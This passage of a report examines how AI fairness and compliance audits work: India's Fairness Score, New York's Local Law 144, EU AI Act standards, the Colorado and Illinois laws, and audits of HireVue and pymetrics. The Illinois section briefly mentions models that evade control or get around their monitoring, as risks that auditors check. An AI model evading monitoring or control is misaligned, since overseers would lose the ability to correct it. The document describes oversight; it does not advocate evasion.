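Here M_ij is the result of metric j for attribute i, M′_j is the ideal result (0 for a difference between groups, 1 for a ratio) and n is the number of metrics. The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all m attributes:

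FS = 1 − √( Σ_i BI_i² / m )

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0.9 or higher counts as fair. The researchers chose a tolerance of 10 percent, which sets this threshold. They say auditors may adjust the tolerance to suit the use.

Two of the five metrics used are the difference and the ratio between the groups' shares of favourable outcomes in the training data. The other three are the gap between the groups in the model's true positive rate, the same gap in its false positive rate, and the average of those two gaps.

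On the Adult income dataset, the Bias Index was 0.19 for race, 0.31 for sex and 0.49 for marital status. The Fairness Score was 0.65, which is a clear fail. But 93 percent of the squared deviations behind the index for race come from one metric, the ratio of 0.60 in the training data. The three gaps in the model's predictions were all below 5 percentage points, and an index based only on them would have been 0.03, well within the tolerance.

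The results for German Credit, a dataset of people classed as good or bad credit risks, are more troubling. The researchers trained one model on the original data and another on data balanced by sex. Positive figures here mean that men had the higher rate.

| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in training data | 8.5 points | 0 |
| Ratio in training data, women to men | 0.88 | 1.00 |
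| Gap in true positive rates | 6.8 points | −8.9 points |
| Gap in false positive rates | 13.3 points | 16.7 points |
| Average of the two gaps | 10.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Fairness Score | 0.896 (fail) | 0.914 (pass) |

Both gaps in the predictions grew, yet the model went from failing to passing. Balancing the training data guaranteed perfect results on the two training-data metrics, which would have raised the score to 0.92 even if the predictions hadn't changed. The average of the two gaps also shrank, because one now favoured women and the other favoured men, so they partly cancelled out. Chance may explain some of the change in the gaps, since the researchers tested each model on only 15 percent of the data.

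Agarwal and colleagues ask the certifier to check every metric against the tolerance band before calculating the score, so a careful certifier would notice the gap of 16.7 points. But the procedure doesn't specify what to do when one metric falls outside the band and the score still passes.

### What the average hides

Fairness metrics can conflict when base rates differ, so a low score may reflect that conflict more than any fault in the tool. In the loan example, 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B would repay. If the training data have the same rates, the first two metrics are a difference of 20 points and a ratio of 0.60. A tool that predicted every repayment correctly would then score 0.80 and fail, and no other tool could do better without a change to the training data. If the auditor applied the first two metrics to the tool's decisions instead, the same tool would still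 score 0.80, while one that approved applicants at random would score a perfect 1.

The lender's actual tool scores 0.79 on all five metrics and 0.93 on the three that concern errors. Agarwal and colleagues write that the score can still be used to compare systems when auditors choose different metrics, but here the same tool fails on the five metrics and passes on the three. Choosing the metrics still means choosing between kinds of fairness, and a reader of the score won't see that choice.

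The score also doesn't show who is at a disadvantage, because squaring a gap removes its direction. And averaging can obscure bias in one attribute when others show little. A system with a Bias Index of 0.17 for sex scores 0.83 and fails. If the auditor adds two attributes with no measured bias, the score rises to 0.90 and the system passes, though its bias by sex is unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that someone could manipulate the choice of attributes. They also accept that a system may be fair without meeting every definition of fairness, which is a good argument against certifying systems by averaging measures of those definitions. Publishing the separate metrics beside the score would solve most of these problems, but the score would then add little.

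### India's fairness standard

The score has nevertheless become part of a national standard. Avinash Agarwal, the paper's first author, works for India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a government body that sets telecom standards. In March 2022, two months after the paper's date, TEC began a public consultation on assessing AI fairness, according to the industry association nasscom (2023). TEC published the final standard in 2023.

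*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's three steps. The assessor uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias as high, medium or low, then chooses metrics and thresholds for the particular use, and finally tests the system and calculates the Bias Index and Fairness Score. The second step takes more account of context than a fixed list of metrics would, but it makes scores from different uses hard to compare. The standard focuses on supervised models for tabular data, and the paper proposes extending it to images, text and large language models.

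Three years after the standard was published, there was still little software for applying it. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) write in *Nishpaksh* that practical tools "remain largely absent" and present their own, a web dashboard that takes users through the three steps and produces a report for certification. Avinash Agarwal is again a co-author.

Their version of the Bias Index measures how far a model is from a "fair" baseline model, whereas the original measures how far it is from the ideal values. In their test on the COMPAS data, they trained the baseline to satisfy demographic parity and compared it with a model trained on race without that constraint. In their published results, the baseline did worse on all five metrics. For example, its gap in selection rates was 18.7 points, compared with 10.6 for the supposedly biased model.

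The Bias Index would be 0.38 for the baseline and 0.18 for the other model if it were measured against the ideal values. Measured against the baseline, it is 0 for the baseline by definition and 0.20 for the other model, so the order reverses. The published figures may contain a mistake, because Prakash and colleagues describe the baseline as close to parity. A user who saw only the final score could not detect such a mistake or the change of formula.

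### Whether labels help buyers

The AI Ethics Impact Group wrote that product labels had proven useful and acceptable to consumers, industry and regulators, but cited no study. The energy label, which it used as its template, is also an easier case because energy use has a unit and a household can compare the label with its electricity bill, whereas a buyer has no similar way to check an A for fairness.

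Strehlitz reports on surveys for the Bertelsmann Stiftung in 2018 and 2022 about the areas in which people would let a computer decide on its own. Acceptance rose in almost every area, and people had fewer reservations where the social impact was small. The surveys didn't test labels, so they are only indirect evidence of what people would want to know, but they suggest that people care about what a system is used for. The label leaves that to the matrix. A letter is simpler than the fairness dashboard that Verheyden and colleagues tested, which many users struggled to understand, but a reader can grasp a letter at once and still be wrong about what it covers.

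In 2022 the consortium behind VDE SPEC 90012 aimed for a binding and internationally recognised label. The spec's closest successor, the MISSION KI standard, sets required grades much as the risk matrix would, but in early 2026 there was still little sign of anyone using it.

Certification marks are the more common format. The IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* programme, still on its website in September 2026, offers a mark for systems that meet ethical criteria. The telecom industry association TM Forum and the consulting firm Accenture are planning a certificate for trustworthy AI governance, according to Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture*. A single mark is easier to read than six letters, but a buyer can't tell from it whether a product is strong on privacy and weak on fairness.

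## Turning legal duties into audit criteria

To check whether a company has obeyed the law, an auditor splits each legal duty into claims that evidence could confirm or refute. A good grade or a certificate doesn't establish compliance. Suppose a law obliges lenders to "test loan tools for discrimination every year". The auditor could split this into three claims: the lender ran a test in the past twelve months, the test covered the version now in use, and it compared the groups that the law protects. Dated test files would support the first claim, version logs the second, and the test results the third. None of the claims concerns the size of any gap between groups, because the duty doesn't cover it.

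### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues built their criterion audit around this kind of splitting. They define audit criteria as observable conditions, all of which a system must meet to count as compliant. Under their definition, each criterion must allow an unambiguous opinion based on evidence the auditor can realistically get.

The audit has five steps. The auditor first uses a questionnaire or interviews to establish what the system consists of and how people use it. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by reading official messages or watching staff repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes a report with a finding on each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. Finally, the system receives a certificate stating whether it passed.

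Lam and colleagues applied the method to Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. They wrote 14 criteria and divided these into 38 more specific ones. The table summarises some of them.

| Subject | Evidence the company has to supply |
|---|---|
| Data | Reasons why the dataset suits the analysis, and proof that it is recent |
| Favourable outcome | Reasons for the outcome it counts, such as being interviewed or being hired, and a list of the settings an employer can change |
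| Impact ratios | A ratio for each group with its margin of error, and an explanation of any ratio below 0.8 |
| Statistical significance | A two-proportion test for samples of 30 or more, and Fisher's exact test for smaller ones |
| Governance | A committee or person responsible for the risk of disparate impact, with influence over changes to the product, and proof that they did their job before the audit |
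| Risk assessment | An assessment of bias risks from the viewpoint of several affected groups, covering more than one dimension, such as likelihood and severity |

Some of these criteria settle open questions. In the earlier example with 60 applicants from group A and 40 from group B, the gap in approval rates was significant on the two-proportion test but not on Fisher's. Under this rule, the auditor would use the two-proportion test and call the gap significant. The cutoff of 30 is a convention, but fixing it in advance prevents a company from picking the test it prefers.

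The city's law requires only the calculations. Lam and colleagues added governance and risk assessment because they doubt that a company can analyse disparate impact properly without them. In their example, a tool shows recruiters several pages of candidates, and those on the first page are much more likely to hear back. A company that hasn't noticed this risk may report a ratio for the whole list instead of measuring who gets onto the first page, and so miss the disparity that matters.

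Even a narrow law leaves room for interpretation. The city told companies in its published guidance not to infer applicants' race or sex. In a public question session and later exchanges, officials suggested to Lam and colleagues that inference might be acceptable for test data, as opposed to records of real applicants. The researchers wrote this exception into their criteria, so part of their standard is based on informal answers that another auditor may not have heard.

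### What the auditor gives an opinion on

The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company meets each criterion, based on whether its evidence is sufficient, appropriate and free from material misstatement. The opinion does not cover whether the tool is fair. The criteria require the company to explain any impact ratio below 0.8 but set no minimum. A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.50 could therefore pass if the company calculated the figure correctly, explained it convincingly and managed its risks as required. If nobody at the company was responsible for managing bias, even a tool with a ratio of 0.95 could fail.

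Readers may also not know what "pass" means. Financial auditors choose between four standard types of opinion, and they use one of them, the disclaimer, to tell investors that they are expressing no opinion. The EU's rules for audits under the Digital Services Act allow three outcomes, which are positive, positive with comments, and negative. Lam and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI audits in general, and New York's law doesn't require a tool to pass its audit.

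That creates a commercial problem for strict auditors, because a company can look for an auditor who asks fewer questions, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. Lam and colleagues all worked for BABL AI, which has performed audits under the New York law since 2022, so they had an interest in persuading buyers that a more thorough audit is worth paying for. But the incentive they describe is real, since an employer can satisfy the law with the calculations alone.

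### Who has to comply with Local Law 144

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. An employer or employment agency that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent audit from the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. The law applies to employers in the city and covers remote jobs that report mainly to a city office.

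A tool that produces a score, ranking or classification is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight, the interview 30 percent and references 30 percent. The score is the heaviest factor, so the law applies. The second gives the score 40 percent and the interview 60 percent, so it needs no audit as long as the score can't overrule the interview. Either employer might reject an applicant with the same score, but only the first has to publish anything. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

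The duties fall on employers even though most of them rent their tools from vendors, who hold the model and its training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring process or part of it.

### How the required figures work

For tools that select people or sort them into classes, the auditor compares selection rates. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares scoring rates:

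scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample / people in the group

In both cases, dividing a group's rate by the highest rate of any group gives its impact ratio.

The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

The scoring rate can hide a disparity in whom an employer hires. In this invented example, 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and the employer interviews the 20 with the highest scores.

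| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Score among the top 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |

The scoring rate gives a reassuring ratio of 0.92, but men are more than twice as likely to get an interview. The scoring rate uses the median score as its cutoff. That cutoff is neutral only in that nobody had to choose it, and few employers interview half of their applicants.

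An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, to avoid ratios distorted by small numbers. But a percentage is a poor guide to whether a group is too small. Among 10,000 applicants, a group of 190 falls below the limit. If a tool selected 30 percent of that group and 50 percent of everyone else, z would be about 5.5, far beyond what chance would explain. Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted 20 percent of impact ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

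Employers that use the same vendor may pool their data if each contributes its own. This helps small employers reach a useful sample size, but good results from a large employer can hide bad results from a small one.

The law sets no pass mark and doesn't apply the four-fifths rule. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that an employer who finds a disparity has no further duty under the law. Other discrimination laws still apply. Publishing the figures is meant to put pressure on employers, since job seekers could avoid those with bad figures, and regulators or lawyers could use the figures as evidence.

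### How many employers published an audit

This pressure works only if employers publish. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking what they found, Wright and colleagues counted these documents:

| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports | Notices to candidates |
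|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

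These figures don't show that 95 percent of employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have hidden the report on an obscure page. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell compliance from violation. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One that used such tools said it had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

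The published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

An employer may have a financial reason to leave a bad audit unpublished. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and half have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish 40 of the 50 good results and two of the 50 bad ones, 95 percent of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8. Nobody knows how close this example is to the truth, because the auditors gave impressions rather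 than a count of tools. But selective publication makes the published ratios weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

More reports appeared later, and by early November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44, covering 116 audits. They had found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm, Eticas.ai, developed to run the legally required tests. Automating the formulas does not solve two of the problems they report, data reliability and the inclusion of demographic groups.

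### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one.

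DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. Better handling would solve only part of the problem, because the department relied on complaints to find violations and applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. According to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing. An employer that published neither an audit nor a notice was therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that published a bad result.

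The audit made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. The basic duties appear unchanged. *Designing for Ethical AI* (August 2026) still describes an annual audit, a published summary, notices to candidates and penalties starting at $500. Stricter enforcement would reveal more about how many employers comply, but the law still wouldn't require anyone to stop using a biased tool, because it sets no pass mark.

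### How the EU's AI Act gets its criteria

Unlike New York's rules, which prescribe a formula, the EU's AI Act states duties in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for the detail. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these at the request of the European Commission, which reviews them and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but they have a strong incentive to do so. As the Commission explains in its request, the law presumes that a high-risk system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers.

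Credit scoring is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the lender's tool would need to meet those requirements. Article 10 requires the provider, usually the developer, to examine its data for biases likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must also take appropriate measures against them. An assessor can't check compliance without knowing which groups to compare, how thorough the examination must be and which measures are appropriate.

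EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act, doesn't answer those questions. It sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the policies and procedures a provider uses to control its work. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October as the date it became applicable as a harmonised standard.

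BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which requires a clear allocation of responsibility and written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting and record-keeping. An assessor of the lender's tool would ask whether the provider has a testing procedure, whether staff follow it and whether records prove this. These are process indicators, so a provider could have an excellent quality management system and a tool that treats women worse, though a good system should make it more likely that somebody notices.

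The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, comes closer to fairness. It covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. To support the duty in Article 10, it has to help an assessor check which biases a provider looked for, how the provider measured them and what it did about them. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286 as the first published standard supporting the Act, so the bias standard was still a draft then, and a draft gives providers no presumption of conformity. Even in the finished standard, it would be difficult to set one pass mark for credit scoring, exam marking and medical software.

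For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. In Lam and colleagues' terms, this is a self-assessment, even if the standard is precise. No independent auditor has to approve the lender's tool before it goes on sale, but clear criteria still matter because authorities can inspect the documents later.

### What the postponement changes

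The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The shortage of criteria was one reason for the delay. Recital 2 of the amendment, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), mentions delays in preparing standards and setting up national bodies for supervision and conformity assessment. Legislators had adopted duties before anyone had written detailed tests for them, and companies found compliance harder than expected.

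Until the new dates, an auditor can use EN 18286 or the text of the Act as voluntary criteria, but providers don't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Other laws still apply, including EU rules against discrimination. The delay gives CEN and CENELEC time to finish the bias standard and assessors time to try it. It also means that people rejected by these systems must wait at least 16 months longer for the protections.

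### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

Standards bodies have long decided how strong a ladder must be, but bias is harder for them because choosing which groups to compare, or how large a gap between them to tolerate, affects the right not to suffer discrimination. Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law leaves these choices to courts. If the bias standard fixed a metric and threshold, the standards body would in practice make many of them before a case reached a judge.

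Critics also worry about who writes the standards. Taking part in a technical committee requires time and expertise that large companies can supply more easily than civil society groups or people who have been refused a loan. Lam and colleagues say fears of corporate capture of AI standards are warranted. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive the process was and what role the Commission itself played in reviewing the standards.

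Public access to standards is another concern, because standards bodies usually sell their documents. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released harmonised standards on toy safety, since such standards form part of EU law and the public has an overriding interest in reading them. This reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to a standard on discrimination.

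Supporters can answer that somebody has to supply the detail. Legislators can't write test procedures for every kind of software, and courts rule on individual cases, often years later. Without a shared standard, each provider would interpret Article 10 in its own way, much as the first Digital Services Act auditors did with "reasonable certainty". The Commission also has to assess a standard positively before publishing its reference, so the committees don't make the final decision. Experts from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, also contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

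The dispute is easier to resolve for some parts of a standard than others. Engineers are well placed to specify how to calculate an error rate, how many cases a test needs and which records to keep, but they have no special authority to decide that a 10-point gap between ethnic groups is acceptable. A standard could require the provider to state and justify its metric and threshold and publish the results, leaving legislators and courts to judge the choice. That would give assessors less certainty than a fixed number, but it would keep the moral decision visible.

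### US federal policy and Colorado's law

The US federal government has been retreating from disparate impact, the legal idea behind New York's impact ratio. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal funds. A year later, the EEOC voted to withdraw the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule, which fits the same policy.

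The president can't repeal a statute by executive order. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability for employers into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so workers can still sue even if the EEOC doesn't help them. Many states also have their own discrimination laws. Employers therefore still have reasons to calculate impact ratios, but less reason to fear a federal investigation. This also weakens New York's law, since the risk of EEOC enforcement was, according to Wright and colleagues, one of the pressures that were supposed to make employers choose fairer tools.

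Colorado tried to create a broader duty with its 2024 AI law, which called for "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Organisations using high-risk systems were to run a risk management programme and complete annual impact assessments, and those that did would be presumed to have taken reasonable care. The law didn't require an independent audit or set a metric, so an assessor would have checked mainly whether the programme and the assessments existed and were adequate.

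The duties were to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026 to allow time for further revision. A federal executive order in December 2025 then singled out the law for criticism and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Because both the date and the content are in dispute, a company has to base its audit criteria on whatever version is in force rather than on the 2024 text.

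### The audits Illinois will require

Illinois requires audits, but for a different kind of risk. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year.

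The Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Bias in hiring or lending falls outside this definition, so the auditors won't check for it.

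Their criteria will come from the Act itself, which requires each developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics and to report on each new model. They will also come from the framework, because the Act requires the developer to comply with it. An auditor could split these duties into claims such as the following, which are illustrations and not part of the Act.

| What the framework must cover | Claim an auditor could test | Possible evidence |
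|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | The developer tested the new model against its published thresholds | Dated test results for that version |
| Review before deployment | The people who approved the release had seen the results and judged the safeguards adequate | Minutes and signed approvals |
| Security of unreleased models | The promised access controls worked throughout the year | Access logs and results of attempted break-ins |
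| Risks from internal use | The developer assessed whether the model could get around its monitoring | Test reports and records of incidents |

The Act lets each developer set its own thresholds. Suppose two developers use the same test of dangerous biological knowledge. One promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 50 percent, and the other for any model that scores above 80 percent. A model that scores 60 percent triggers the safeguards at the first company but not at the second. An auditor could find both companies compliant because both followed their frameworks, even though the second released its model without the extra safeguards that the first would have applied. A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The auditor therefore has to establish which version applied when the company made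 each decision.

Vague promises are also hard to audit. If a company promises only "appropriate safeguards" in its framework, the auditor has no suitable criterion, as ISAE 3000 defines the term, and has to supply one. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These cover how to gather evidence and form an opinion, but not which safeguards are enough to keep a model from helping someone make a weapon.

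While the bill was under debate, John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, said nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Legislators then added detail, and the final Act requires auditors to demonstrate competence, including access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. After those amendments, a representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations".

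The auditor's report has to state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act, along with other materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, even if the result is unfavourable, but it can redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If it redacts the thresholds or test results, outsiders will learn that the company kept its promises but won't be able to judge whether those promises were strict enough.

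## What happened when organisations used these criteria

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, but companies have commissioned voluntary ethics audits since at least 2020. A few of these are documented well enough to show how the criteria worked in practice.

### AstraZeneca's ethics audit

The drug company AstraZeneca published five principles for AI in November 2020 and hired an outside firm a year later to check how well it was following them. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) describes the process, based on 12 months of observing the company and interviews with 18 people. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate, and the paper doesn't name the auditing firm because of a confidentiality agreement.

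The auditors reviewed AstraZeneca's overall governance and then looked closely at selected projects. They interviewed managers and read sample documents but did not examine any code, datasets or model outputs. One employee told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" The company had no complete inventory of its AI systems, partly because staff disagreed about what counted as AI, so the auditors relied on the business to help choose the projects.

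The auditors' metrics measured how far teams followed good practice in software development and had safeguards in place. AstraZeneca's criteria would hardly have supported any other kind of metric. The company had broken each principle down into more specific commitments, but one of those for fairness was "We treat people and communities fairly and equitably". An auditor would have to choose groups, a metric and a pass mark before testing an outcome against that commitment. Systems bought from suppliers were a further problem, because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data used to train them.

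Mökander and Floridi defend the focus on process because it requires less access to proprietary information and helps a company improve its future systems. They concede that such an audit can't verify claims about the effects of AI systems.

The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was "fair" or "robust", rather than using a yes-or-no checklist. The audit was most productive when staff and auditors debated different ways of measuring a model. Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main purpose of metrics is to "spark ethical deliberation", inform design and make a system's values visible, not to decide whether the system is ethical. This approach makes sense for an audit written for AstraZeneca's own managers, but it would be much less useful to a patient or a regulator, who needs a finding that a second auditor could reproduce.

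The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly one employee's working year, and included no technical tests. Some of its effects came before it began, as managers briefed their teams on the principles and departments set up procedures to show the auditors. The researchers did not measure whether any AI system changed as a result.

### Missing records in two pilot audits

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure for auditing individual systems instead of a whole company. The auditor maps a system onto four phases (defining the task, managing the data, building the model and deploying it) and selects the steps worth checking. The questions for each step come from the assessment list that grew out of the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. The team tried the procedure on two systems from members of its own research consortium.

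The first system recommends settings for a safety-critical machine component, and an engineer picks one from a ranked list. The system was almost ready for sale, but some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible to the auditors. The developers also hadn't logged which recommendations the engineers chose, so nobody could tell whether they simply took the top one. The auditors suggested keeping such a log, or sometimes shuffling the list to see whether engineers noticed. They also asked for documented thresholds for acceptable performance, because an auditor needs them to decide whether the system passes.

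The second system was the camera software of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with rehabilitation exercises. If the software detects pain in a patient's face, the robot stops. Ethicists had already studied the project at length, but the developers had not yet produced enough records of their data and models for a full audit. The auditors postponed the questions on fairness until there was more evidence. Fairness matters here because if the software misses pain more often in some groups of patients, the robot could keep hurting them.

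Benbouzid and colleagues coloured each step on a diagram to show what they had audited, and they call the result "audit coverage". This is a good way to stop a partial audit from passing as a complete one, but they used yellow inconsistently. In the text it marks steps they considered irrelevant, while in the captions it marks steps they expected but found missing. Readers need to know which meaning applies, because only a missing step counts against the developer.

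They give no figure for the hours spent, but they report that auditing late significantly raises the cost of compliance because failures become harder to trace to their causes. Two pilots are little evidence for a general rule, but the first shows how late auditing can raise the cost.

### Two audits of hiring tools

In 2020, two American companies that sell tools for screening job applicants invited outsiders to audit them. HireVue scores recorded video interviews and games. A privacy group had already complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's use of AI, according to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021). The company hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's firm, which published its findings in *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020). pymetrics scores applicants on how they play online games and compares them with an employer's best current staff.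 Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues audited its software and described the audit in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*.

| | HireVue | pymetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | ORCAA | Researchers at Northeastern University |
| Scope | Ready-made tests for early-career applicants | The process for building and testing game-based models |
| Access | Company documents, and interviews with staff and outsiders | Source code, eight notebooks used to build models, and the full data for one model |
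| Criteria | Stakeholders' concerns, including compliance with the four-fifths rule | The company's claim to meet the four-fifths rule, split into five questions |
| Left out | Tests customised for a client; checks on whether HireVue made the promised fixes | Whether the games predict job performance; combinations of race and sex; results after launch |
| Finding | The tests "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | Passed, subject to stated limits |

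ORCAA asked people inside and outside HireVue how the tool could fail them, including organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It sorted their concerns with its Ethical Matrix and agreed a list of fixes with the company. On bias, ORCAA describes HireVue's own rule against releasing a test if one group's impact ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that ORCAA did not look at the code or the training data, though HireVue said it had not restricted access. The finding on bias therefore depends heavily on what HireVue told ORCAA.

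Wilson and colleagues could check much more directly. They confirmed that pymetrics' code calculated impact ratios correctly and that its models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed the code manipulated data, as a dishonest employer might, and could not get a biased model past the tests. One weakness was that the software let data scientists release untested models. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

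Before the audit began, pymetrics and the auditors agreed that the auditors would not question the four-fifths rule, the metric or the choice of groups. The audit could therefore show that pymetrics tested its models as it said it did, but not that the test was the right one.

The audit cost $104,465, according to the contract published by Northeastern University. The last third of the payment was due within 30 days of completion, but Wilson and colleagues write that the university received all the money before they delivered their findings. By comparison, the European Commission estimated that certifying one system under the AI Act would cost 16,800 to 23,000 euros on average, a figure that critics call too low.

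### How the companies presented the results

HireVue (2021) announced the result in a press release, claiming that it "leads the industry" in ethical AI for hiring. The company described the tests ORCAA had examined as "a representative use case", but ORCAA had written that the case was not necessarily common or representative of the business, because it had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. HireVue also publicised its removal of facial analysis in the release, but VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* points out that the company had decided on this before the audit. Anyone who wanted to read the eight-page report had to sign a legal agreement first.

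HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because it made the report available and specified in the release which scenario the audit covered. The release does mention early-career candidates, but a reader who saw only the quoted finding would probably assume it applied to HireVue's products in general.

In its marketing, pymetrics (2023) compared an AI audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it. The comparison overstates what the 2020 audit covered, because the auditors had not examined whether the company's games identify good employees. The company's chief executive told HR Brew that a validation study was under review for publication (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

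### What pymetrics' models did in use

Six years after the audit, a much larger study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), showed how pymetrics' models had treated real applicants. It analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. pymetrics supplied the data and had no right to edit or block the research.

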